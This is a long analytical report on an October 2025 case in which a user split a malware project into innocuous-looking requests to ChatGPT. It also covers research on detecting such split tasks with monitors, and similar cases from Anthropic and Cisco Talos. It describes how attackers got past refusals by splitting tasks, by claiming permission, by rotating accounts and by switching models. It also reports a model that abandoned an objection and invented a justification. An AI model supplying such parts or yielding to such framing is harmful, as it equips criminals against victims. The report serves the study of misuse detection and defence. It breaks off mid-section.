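# OpenAI's October 2025 case of malware built from separately requested parts

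## What OpenAI reported in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had banned several accounts whose Russian-speaking user was developing malware (malicious software). ChatGPT had refused direct requests for malicious code but answered narrower requests for individual pieces of code. OpenAI thought the user had probably then put those pieces together outside ChatGPT. The project included a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker secretly control a victim's computer, and credential stealers, which collect saved passwords and similar data. OpenAI described the case in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one in a series of reports on abuse that it began in February 2024.

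Readers might conclude from this case that a model that decides request by request whether to help cannot stop this kind of use. They might also conclude that the operator (OpenAI's word for the person behind the accounts) gained little from it anyway. How far the case supports either conclusion depends on what OpenAI saw and exactly what the model agreed to write.

### Refusals and dual-use requests

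Developers train models to refuse some requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the older form of this training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper from August 2025. The model learns either to comply fully with a prompt it treats as safe or to decline one it treats as unsafe. It chooses based on the request and the conversation it can see, so its refusals are per-request.

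They say the problem is that the model decides whether to answer or refuse based on the intent a prompt seems to express. They gave o3, a model OpenAI had trained this way, two prompts asking for the same calculations about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, giving figures, and refused the one with a blunter opening.

Engineering questions like these are dual-use requests, which a legitimate developer and a criminal could make in the same words. Such requests are common in programming. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

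OpenAI's remedy, which it built into GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, was to judge the answer rather than the prompt. During training, each answer's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both rated between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, and on a doubtful request the model scores best by helping in general terms and leaving out the operational detail. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. But both ratings still depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so a harmless-looking piece of code can score well even if it is one of many pieces of something harmful.

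### The malware and its ordinary relatives

A remote-access trojan lets an attacker get into an infected computer and control it, according to the Australian Federal Police's definition. The victim usually doesn't know. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's public guide, *Can A Hacker Take Over Your Computer?*, describes a stranger who can read files and messages and take over the webcam or microphone.

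A credential stealer takes data and does not need to control the computer. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the stolen data can include passwords, session logins, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, which criminals use themselves or sell. A session login can be as useful to a criminal as a password, because the browser uses it to show that the user has already signed in. The business is large. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that authorities from ten countries took down one credential stealer, one remote-access trojan and a network of hijacked computers in November 2025. The infrastructure behind them had infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

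Very little of the code in such programs is specific to crime. A company's help desk uses remote-desktop software that sends a picture of the user's screen to the technician and the technician's mouse and keyboard input back. Much of what a remote-access trojan does is the same, but without the consent of the computer's owner. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) makes the more general point that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

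### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI has a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers who look for abuse of its service. They use a mix of the company's own technology and traditional investigative methods, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a discussion recorded for the report's release. They ban the accounts they judge abusive, share what they have learned with other companies, and write up some of the results. In the release notice, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) described the October report as case studies from the past quarter and said OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

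OpenAI sees what users type and what its models answer, but much less of what happens next. In another case in the same report, a user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a surveillance tool. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, said that OpenAI's limited view left it with no evidence of whether anyone ever built the tool. Outside readers see even less, since OpenAI published its summary of the Russian-language case but none of the conversations.

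### The case study

OpenAI published the same text in its full report and separately as *Cyber Operation* (2025). It begins with who was behind the accounts. OpenAI tied them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because its investigators had seen the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel dedicated to such groups. This is the only evidence from outside OpenAI's own systems, and the case depends heavily on it because much of the code could have had an innocent explanation. OpenAI did not describe the posts, which might have shown a finished program or only a screenshot of a chat. It also worded the link cautiously, saying that the accounts "appear to be affiliated" with the groups.

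OpenAI also judged that a single Russian-language operator was managing the accounts, using proxies (relays that hide where a connection comes from) and short-lived hosting. It did not explain how it had linked the accounts.

ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, of which OpenAI named only two kinds: exploits, which take advantage of a flaw in other software, and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. "So", OpenAI went on, the operator typically used the model to obtain "building-block code". The word "so" implies that the operator divided the project up because of the refusals. That would make this task splitting in the researchers' sense: asking for a harmful project as separate parts, each of which could have a legitimate use. This may well be right, but programmers divide nearly everything they write into parts, and a malware developer who had never met a refusal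 might have asked for many of the same pieces. OpenAI gave no timeline that would settle the question. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a cybersecurity news site's account of the report, made the claim more definite, describing the operator as a group of cybercriminals who "pivoted" to building blocks after their first requests failed.

The pieces covered a large part of what the two kinds of malware need. Some converted an ordinary program into a form that another program could load and run in memory. Others extracted the passwords and cookies stored in a browser, read cryptocurrency wallet files, monitored the clipboard (where a computer keeps copied text), or packaged files and sent them through an automated Telegram account. Some code made a program harder for antivirus software to recognise, and some streamed video and imitated a user's input, which are functions of the trojan. The operator also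 got help with the servers and tunnels for running the malware remotely.

The requests varied a lot in difficulty. Many required deep knowledge of Windows and rounds of debugging, while others asked for code to automate chores such as generating passwords in bulk or filling in job applications. OpenAI's subtitle for the case describes the developer as "vibe-coding", or letting a model write software from loose instructions, which fits the chores better than the debugging.

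The operator kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. This is probably the most important detail in the case for the question of per-request refusal, because a model answering any one request had access to only part of a project that was visible across the conversations. OpenAI did not report how long the accounts had been active before it noticed them, or whether an automated alarm, a tip or the Telegram channel had drawn its attention.

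OpenAI disabled all the accounts and shared technical indicators with industry partners. It said it had found no evidence that the operator had gained capabilities beyond what public sources already offered.

OpenAI inferred what happened after the model answered. It wrote that the operator "likely assembled" the pieces into malicious workflows, a weaker claim than saying that a finished trojan existed. Its models had not run any of the operator's tools, and it could not verify activity off its platform. OpenAI did say the operator generated "working code", which could mean code that ran or code still in progress. The case study does not establish that the malware infected anyone.

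The case study also doesn't give the number of prompts, refusals or victims, so outsiders can't work out how often ChatGPT refused this operator's requests. It doesn't name the model version either. This matters because GPT-5 launched in August, during the quarter the report covers. The operator may have been using a model trained on binary refusals, one trained to limit the detail in its answers, or both.

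### How innocuous were the requests?

OpenAI wrote that the banned users in the report's cyber cases had generally made "otherwise innocuous requests" and had probably used the results maliciously elsewhere. It likened these requests to what it called the gray zone, meaning prompts and outputs that could point to innocent activity or to abuse, depending on the context, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI said it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model, to catch abuse in the gray zone without getting in the way of ordinary users.

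Translation is a fair example of a gray zone, but it doesn't represent well what the Russian-language operator obtained. OpenAI described clipboard monitoring, simple tools for sending data out and code for disguising programs as "not inherently malicious". A few lines later, though, it lists ways to bypass three Windows protections: the prompt that appears before a program takes administrator rights, the warning about unrecognised downloads, and the label Windows puts on files from the internet. It also lists clipboard replacement instead of monitoring. Thieves use clipboard replacement to swap a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied for one of their own, so that the victim's payment goes to them.

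Setting the components beside lawful software that does something similar shows how uneven the list is.

| What the code does | Lawful software with a similar function |
| --- | --- |
| Streams video and imitates mouse and keyboard input | Help-desk and remote-working tools |
| Packs up files and uploads them | Backup tools |
| Extracts passwords and cookies stored by a browser | Tools for switching browsers; forensic examination |
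| Makes a program harder for antivirus software to recognise | Some copy protection; authorised security tests |
| Gets past Windows warnings | Installers on a company's own computers; authorised security tests |
| Replaces copied text, alongside code that reads cryptocurrency wallets | Tools that tidy copied text, though these have no need of the wallet code |

Without other information, a model would have little reason to refuse a request for the backup code. It is harder to imagine an innocent user requesting the code further down the table, and the code in the last row is suspicious because of the other code that accompanies it.

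OpenAI's account of its safeguards explains why the model still helped. OpenAI wrote that its models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use. Taken literally, that rule blocks few requests. Security testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, have a lawful reason to want almost any technique a thief wants, so a model following this rule will supply a part even when criminal use is much more likely. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the models had refused whenever these users crossed into "clearly malicious territory", according to the television station KERO's report *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. That claim is hard to test because OpenAI offered no standard for "clearly malicious" apart from the requests its models had refused.

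Other OpenAI documents set different limits on what a model should help with. Yuan and colleagues describe a policy of judging an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The policy counts troubleshooting as help that can do so, and repeatedly debugging a tool for extracting passwords seems like a possible example. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which came out three weeks before the October report and covers a coding model, is more permissive in tone. OpenAI trained that model to refuse certain high-risk requests about malware but to handle dual-use ones "without excessive refusal or hedging", because legitimate low-level work on operating systems can involve similar techniques. The model scored a perfect 1 on a set of malware-refusal tests picked by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI did not publish the tests, so outsiders can infer little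 from the score about how the model responds when parts are requested one by one.

By February 2026 OpenAI had finer categories. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) separates low-risk dual-use help, which the model gives in full, from high-risk dual-use help, where it withholds the riskier content, and from harmful actions, which it should refuse. Harmful actions include stealing credentials and removing data from third parties' systems. That same month, OpenAI also used credential theft as its example of a clearly malicious request. Yet the operator in the 2025 case got code for extracting credentials from a browser. Whether running such code is theft depends on whose computer it runs on, which a request for code seldom reveals.

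The October case involved two failures. Some parts, such as the file uploader, looked harmless, and the model could not reasonably have caught them by judging each request alone. Other parts were suspicious on their own, and the model supplied them because it allowed anything with a conceivable lawful use. A stricter model could have refused those requests individually, but it would also have turned away some testers and system administrators.

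OpenAI lists these problems separately in its 2026 list of remaining risks. One entry covers "policy gray areas", where experts disagree about how to label a request. Another, which OpenAI marks as under-studied, is "mosaic decomposition risk", the chance that someone breaks a complex campaign into smaller steps and gets help that counts as low-risk with each. OpenAI published none of the prompts from the Russian-language case, so it is unclear how much of the case belongs under each heading. For example, "clipboard-hijack" may be the investigators' name for something the operator asked for in much blander words.

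## Experiments on judging requests one at a time

No model could have told from the request alone that a harmless-looking part, such as the file uploader, was meant for malware. Researchers have formalised this problem and measured how well automated monitors recognise split tasks with and without access to a user's other requests.

### Identical requests from different users

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a split task as one in which a user divides a harmful goal into requests that together accomplish it, though no single request does.

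A legitimate developer may need one of the same parts and send exactly the same request, qᵢ. A rule that depends only on qᵢ can't distinguish the developer from the criminal, so it must either supply the part to both or refuse both. Refusing at random would only give both users the same odds of refusal. A more capable model wouldn't help either, because nothing in the text separates the two users.

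ChatGPT uses slightly more information than this rule does, since it also has the conversation so far. But the argument still applies to requests made in separate conversations, as at least some of the October operator's requests were.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument in *LLM Censorship*, with malware as their main example. A filter that checks one output at a time can guarantee only that each output is acceptable, but acceptable functions can be combined into an unacceptable program. They noted that, in the extreme case, the parts are single characters, which a model must be able to output to be useful.

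In the extreme case, a user who asks for a program one character at a time must already have it, so the model contributes nothing. As the parts get smaller, each one looks less suspicious, but the user has to know more about how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues accept this as a practical limit on the attack. It is unclear how much the October operator already knew about fitting the parts together.

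A provider could try to limit what a user learns from all the answers combined. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) works out how much that would hurt honest users. It measures leakage as the increase in an attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question, giving more weight to increases that leave the attacker nearly certain. Under some assumptions about how the answers relate to each other, leakage adds up across answers, so a provider capping the total over k answers must limit each one to 1/k of the cap.

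The paper analyses a defence that meets the cap by withholding answers at random. If the provider will tolerate no more leakage over ten questions than the single most revealing answer could cause, the model can answer only a tenth of the time, and an honest user who asks the same questions gets a tenth of the benefit.

They also prove a limit for every defence that meets such a cap. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know. This is a problem for security testers, who often need the same information as attackers. However, the proof concerns guarantees against the worst possible attacker, and a provider that aims only to stop most attackers need not limit honest users as much.

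### Parts that are suspicious in themselves

This argument does not fully fit the October case. A task counts as split as long as no part achieves the whole goal, but a part can fall well short of that goal and still look bad, as the code for extracting browser passwords does.

What matters for refusing a request is how many of the people who send it mean harm. If one in 10,000 people asking for an uploader is a criminal, refusing them all is absurd. If half the people asking for clipboard replacement alongside wallet-reading code are criminals, refusing them all looks sensible, even though the rule still can't tell the two halves apart. (Both proportions are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

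So the argument proves that per-request refusal can't block every part of every project without refusing legitimate developers. It doesn't show how many parts of a real project a stricter model could block without refusing too many of them. A provider may not have to block every part, since a malware developer missing one essential part has to write it or find it elsewhere.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used their DecompBench test to give seven AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) harmful tasks, either whole or split into parts that looked harmless. Six of the seven refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6% of the same tasks in parts, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any part. The test used simulated workplace tasks, such as tampering with company records, rather than malware development.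 The researchers also designed each part to look harmless, so the results don't measure how often real malware projects can be split that way.

Models were more resistant in a test with less innocent parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, used a weak model to break dangerous biology questions into smaller ones, then put those to stronger models. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48% of the smaller ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, answered 3% and 42%. Both models still failed to answer more than half of the smaller questions.

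### Detecting split tasks from prompts

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a separate detector could recognise the parts. They generated 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. They split such questions into prompts for the harmful cases. For the harmless cases, they split questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, which leading models almost always answer.

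They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts from split tasks, which is not much better than guessing. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering something it would otherwise refuse. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the prompts from their experiment. A real provider wouldn't have examples from an attack it was about to face. Even with this advantage, the classifier's score rose only to 0.76 on split tasks, compared with 0.89 on jailbreaks.

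Next they tested a history-based monitor. A busy user's history can be too long for a model to judge all at once, so they used the trained classifier to rank each user's prompts and had a model judge up to 30 of the most suspicious ones together. As the judge, they tried both the trained classifier and a general-purpose model almost nine times as large.

| Detector | AUC on single prompts | AUC on a user's most suspicious prompts |
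| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard classifier, untrained | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Same classifier, trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history barely helped the small classifier but helped the larger model much more, probably because the larger model was better at working out what the prompts had in common. If so, history-based monitoring should improve as models do, although this experiment compared only two models.

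Harmless requests in the history remained a problem for the monitor. When it was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13 to 19% of its flags were correct. The classifier that judged single prompts did far worse. When only one prompt in 400 was harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, compared with 18% for the history-based monitor.

These scores don't transfer directly to malware. Both groups of prompts came from questions about hazardous knowledge, so they were harder to tell apart than a split task is from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most of which involves nothing dangerous. But a provider looking for someone like the October operator has a similar difficulty, because people doing legitimate low-level work on Windows make similar requests. The prompts were also questions with answers, whereas the operator wanted code and repeated help debugging it.

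### Monitoring whole conversations

A benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, published in October 2026, is closer to how people use AI agents. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of a user, an agent and the agent's software tools. Many cover a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The main set for split tasks has 1,165 transcripts, about half of them harmful.

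On that set, a monitor given one message at a time had an AUC of 0.90, and one given the full history had an AUC of 0.96. The difference was larger at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged). At a rate of 10%, the single-message monitor caught 78% of the harmful conversations and the full-history monitor caught 96%.

The single-message monitor in this benchmark scored 0.90, compared with Brown and colleagues' 0.60, perhaps largely because it judged the agent's messages and not the user's requests. An agent that has followed a conversation may reveal the purpose of its next step when describing it, so its message can contain information that the request lacked. Some of the harmful steps were also blatant, such as collecting employees' passwords by email and sending them to the attacker. The 0.90 is therefore not evidence against the formal argument,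 which concerns a rule based only on qᵢ.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the monitors flagged harmful conversations at the right time. In each harmful conversation, they marked the interval from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the user's overall goal. The best monitor's first flag fell inside that interval in only about half the harmful conversations. For the full-history monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations, the figure was 17%.

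Most of the badly timed flags came too early, but some were early by only one message, flagging the user's request instead of the agent's response to it. An early flag may help a provider that only wants to know whom to watch. It is a poor basis for cutting someone off, since the agent hasn't done anything harmful yet and the user may never ask it to. When a flag comes late in a malware case, the operator keeps whatever code the model has already written.

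On most of the models tested, monitors judging the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as errors, which makes sense if the monitor's job is to stop harmful actions. But the flags could help find a user like the October operator, because the refused requests for exploits and keyloggers would make the later requests for parts look much more suspicious to anyone who saw both.

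All of these results come from synthetic data. The users' requests came from an earlier dataset, but a single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote every agent message and invented every tool's output. The simulated tools included one for creating viruses, which few real agents have. Gemma was also the monitor in the main tests. Pramod and colleagues repeated the central comparisons with other models as monitors, which reduces the worry that Gemma was just recognising its own writing, but they used the same conversations. They caution against treating the AUCs as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

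### How much a flag proves

Nearly half the conversations in the main split-task set were harmful. On a real service the share is presumably tiny, which makes a flag weaker evidence of harm. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious, and its monitor detects 94% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Those rates are about what the better monitors achieved on Pramod and colleagues' split tasks.

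- Correct flags: 10 × 0.94 = 9.4
- False flags: 99,990 × 0.10 = 9,999

The provider gets about 10,000 flags, of which about 9 are correct. AUC doesn't reflect this, because it is based on comparisons between one harmful case and one harmless case, regardless of how many there are of each. For even half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,600 harmless users.

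The number of malicious users is made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With 1,000 malicious users instead of 10, more than 90% of flags would still be false. The example also understates how many harmless users would be flagged, because the benchmark's 10% is a rate per conversation. If errors were independent, a harmless user with ten conversations would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag.

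Monitors can do better than 10%. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that combines weak signals from many accounts, using 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 66% of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor, when each wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. At the 66% and 1.5% rates, the service in the example would get 6 or 7 correct flags and about 1,500 false ones.

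Automatically banning every flagged user in the original example would exclude about 1,000 harmless people for each malicious one. But a flag still raises the chance that a user is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is a good reason to investigate flagged users further, provided that doing so takes little effort and does little harm to the innocent ones.

Ten thousand cases are too many for human investigators to study closely, so the next step would probably be a slower automated check. If it kept 90% of the malicious users and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about 8 malicious and 100 harmless users would remain, a manageable number. Clearing 99% is optimistic because the harmless users who set off the first monitor are likely to include security testers and others whose work looks most like crime, and they would tend to set off the second check for the same reasons.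 Telling them apart from criminals may take evidence from outside the conversations, like the Telegram posts that OpenAI's investigators found.

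## Similar cases on live services

Many of the people AI companies have banned for cyber abuse were doing work similar to the October operator's. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) used Anthropic's Claude models to develop malware. About 65% worked on disguising files or code and 56% on collecting data from a computer, both also part of the October project.

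The figures don't show how many of these users split a task to get past refusals. They also overrepresent people who did a lot through one account, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. Someone who asked for one harmless-looking piece of code and left would probably not be in the sample, even if Anthropic had banned them.

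### ScopeCreep: a new account for each improvement

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), published four months before the October report, describes a roughly similar case involving a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account.

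The developer hid the malware in a fake copy of a tool that draws a crosshair on the screen for video games. Running the fake tool downloaded more malicious files, which could steal passwords and session logins and alert the developer over Telegram. OpenAI could only infer in the October case that the operator had assembled a program, but in this case the fake tool was in a public code repository, and samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files against many antivirus programs. OpenAI thought attackers had probably used the malware against real people but saw no sign that it had spread widely.

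Many of the developer's requests were routine. One conversation was about a failing web connection, and another was about moving a server program to more robust software. The developer also asked for help changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus, which was more suspicious, although system administrators change those settings too.

Changing accounts weakens any monitor that checks one account at a time, because each account's history contains a single conversation. The history-based monitors that did well in experiments had access to all of a user's prompts or a whole conversation. A provider facing someone like this developer first has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

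OpenAI found the activity anyway, through what it called its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It didn't explain how the process works, how many accounts the developer had used or how much help they had received by then. An automated system may have detected that several accounts were being used to build the same program. Or one suspicious request may have triggered an alert and led investigators to the other accounts. Only the first would mean that OpenAI can recognise a project from parts that each look harmless.

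OpenAI connected accounts that the developer had tried to keep separate, banned them, and worked with the company hosting the repository to take it down. OpenAI said that by using ChatGPT to work faster, the developer had given it a chance to spot the malware early.

### The Korean- and Chinese-language accounts

Two more cases in the October report involved similar coding help. The first was a group of Korean-language accounts. OpenAI said each account kept to one subject, such as converting a browser extension from Chrome to Safari or setting up a private network. This looks a little like ScopeCreep, but it may just have been a team dividing its work, since many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods. The users also asked for code to extract saved passwords and cookies from browsers, and drafted phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up information or opening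 something harmful). OpenAI placed many of their requests in the dual-use gray zone.

The second case involved a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted phishing emails at least as much as code. According to OpenAI, the users wrote to targets in Chinese, English and Japanese, and asked for help debugging their tools and encrypting the traffic between malware and the people controlling it. Nearly every legitimate web developer also encrypts traffic.

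In both cases, OpenAI's published evidence about who the users were came largely from outside ChatGPT. The Korean-language activity overlapped with research by the security company Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, although OpenAI said it could not independently establish who was responsible. At least one of the Chinese-language accounts was registered with an email address that attackers had reportedly used for phishing. As with the Telegram posts in the Russian-language case, OpenAI did not say whether it found the accounts through this outside evidence or only used it to confirm a suspicion.

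### Logs from attackers' own machines

All of these cases were reported by the company whose model the attackers used, so they include only people that company caught. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found logs of prompts that some attackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). AI coding tools often keep such logs on the user's own computer. The exposed logs came from several companies' tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

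In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) presented the findings for a team of six at Talos. He described the collection of logs as "a significant corpus", but the coverage in Axios doesn't say how many there were.

It is also hard to tell how often attackers split their work. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reported that attackers spread projects over several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. He named this and false claims of ownership as the most common ways around the models' safeguards, but gave no percentages. Biasini, however, wrote that "most of the time" the attacker simply told the model that the work was allowed, and the model complied. So splitting was probably common, but it doesn't seem to have been the main method.

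This makes the October operator's approach look less important than it does in isolation. A model can check neither whether a user owns a server nor what a file uploader is for, and lying about permission takes less effort than splitting up a project. Even if a provider learned to recognise every split task, it would still have to deal with users who ask for the whole thing and claim to be security testers.

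Mascellino's clearest example of splitting up a task was Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that ran campaigns unattended. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. They may not have done this only to hide the objective, because developers of legitimate software also divide work among agents.

In a case from November 2025, an agent likewise carried out the parts itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent and told it that it was doing defensive testing, but Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was so sustained.

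The refusals that Talos found in the logs often came too late or didn't last:

- A model objected to helping an inexperienced attacker with a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but it had already written the basic version. The attacker eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.
- Another model described a bulk-email project as close to phishing, then changed its mind when the user claimed that the recipients were his own customers. It also made up a further justification that the user had not offered.
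- One attacker met a refusal partway through an operation and switched to a model without such restrictions, which finished the work.

Logs from attackers' machines can show activity that a model provider can't see. When the attacker switched models, the first provider would have seen only a refusal and then no further requests, and might reasonably have counted that as a success. The machines can also hold evidence of what happened after the model answered, which OpenAI could not see in October. Axios reported that Talos had traced one French-speaking attacker who scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords or source code from 54 systems.

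But Talos could study only attackers who had made a mistake. More careful attackers, who may also be better at hiding their aims from a model, are probably underrepresented. So are people who used a chatbot through its website rather than a coding tool that stores logs locally. Some of the people in the collection may not have been criminals. One of Biasini's three categories was people looking for software flaws, including for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Some of those who said they had permission may have been telling the truth.

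### Why published cases give no detection rate

The providers' reports have a different bias, because a case appears in one only if the provider caught the user and then decided to write about it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the cases it described "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found. OpenAI may have picked the Russian-language case for the same reason, and a larger set of more ordinary cases might have given a different impression of how often users split tasks.

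Readers also can't work out what share of attackers the providers catch. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported 40 or more networks that used its models. To take two invented totals, that would be at least 80% of them if there were 50 and about 1% if there were 4,000. More published cases could mean better detection, more abuse or just more reporting.

Attackers who use several services make this even harder. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and an operation may use different AI models at different stages. The Chinese-language users in the October report had looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had done so.

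Logs like those that Talos found could help measure how often providers detect attackers. If Talos told each provider which accounts appeared in the logs, the provider could count how many it had already banned. The resulting detection rate would cover only attackers careless enough to expose their logs.

### Measures beyond refusal

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a policy plan from April 2026, describes several protections that don't rely on the model declining a request. Automated classifiers screen for abuse while people are using the models. OpenAI also monitors activity afterwards and checks possible misuse against outside intelligence to identify known attackers and hijacked accounts.

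As part of the plan, OpenAI also says it must be ready to lower users' usage limits, make them sign in again, move them to a more restricted level of access or remove them if the risk increases. It gives no figures for how often it has done any of this. Graduated measures make sense when most of a monitor's flags are wrong, because signing in again burdens a harmless user much less than losing the account. OpenAI also wants AI companies to share abuse patterns faster to deal with attackers who move between services.

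Verified access deals more directly with the problem that a security tester and a criminal can send identical requests. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gives security professionals more capable models that refuse less, and vets them more strictly for more powerful access. The provider then knows something about the tester that isn't in the request. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was directing higher-risk dual-use work on its most capable models through this program, while blocking individual requests for prohibited activity such as ransomware development.

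These schemes cover the riskier kinds of help, so a malware developer with an ordinary account could still ask for a file uploader.

Individuals who want to join OpenAI's Trusted Access programme must pass a government ID check, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of their device, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device used for signing in, and gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system resists phishing, according to OpenAI's announcement of the security rules. The rules address the danger of stolen accounts. Axios reported that some of the attackers Talos studied appeared to be using stolen business AI accounts, and a stolen Trusted Access account would be more useful to a criminal than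 an ordinary one.

These safeguards also affect legitimate users. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI says it may temporarily limit access while it reviews activity that crosses certain thresholds, and that it may occasionally flag genuine security research. It expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic, though that could still include many security researchers. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, self-described legitimate users complained that they couldn't pass verification, including one who said OpenAI had approved them before. These few complaints don't show how common the problem is.

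Refusals can also hinder defenders during an attack. According to Cisco Talos, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached in July 2026, the main AI model its staff were using refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed their response. Biasini, who had found the models too easy to persuade, told IT Brew, in *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, that a model also can't be telling defenders "No" during an incident. Verified access could prevent some of these refusals, but a company would have to complete the checks before an attack began.

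## How much help the operator gained

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that its models gave the operator "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what several public sources could have supplied. OpenAI's Michael Flossman told reporters much the same about every case the company had disrupted, saying his team saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to KERO.

Flossman conceded that the attackers gained something, but neither he nor the case study put a figure on it. Finding no evidence of a new capability doesn't show that the gain was zero. Measuring the gain would require comparing what similar developers could build with and without ChatGPT. OpenAI described no such comparison, and it couldn't see the finished program, if there was one. It would have seen even less if the operator also used other companies' models. Ben Nimmo told reporters that when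 attackers do that, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it would have been embarrassing to find that ChatGPT had given criminals a new capability. Its finding that ChatGPT had not is still believable, because remote-access trojans and credential stealers are much older than ChatGPT. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, also reports that most cybercrime relies on code and scripts that already circulate among criminals. But a model can be very useful without offering anything new. Most of what professional programmers ask a model is also in public documentation, and many still find that the model saves them time.

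### Uplift over the next-best tool

How much a model helped depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Brown and colleagues, who also ran the detection experiment on split questions, define misuse uplift as the difference between two success rates on the same set of harmful tasks, T:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and r_weak is the share that a weaker but unrestricted model completes when the attacker asks it directly.

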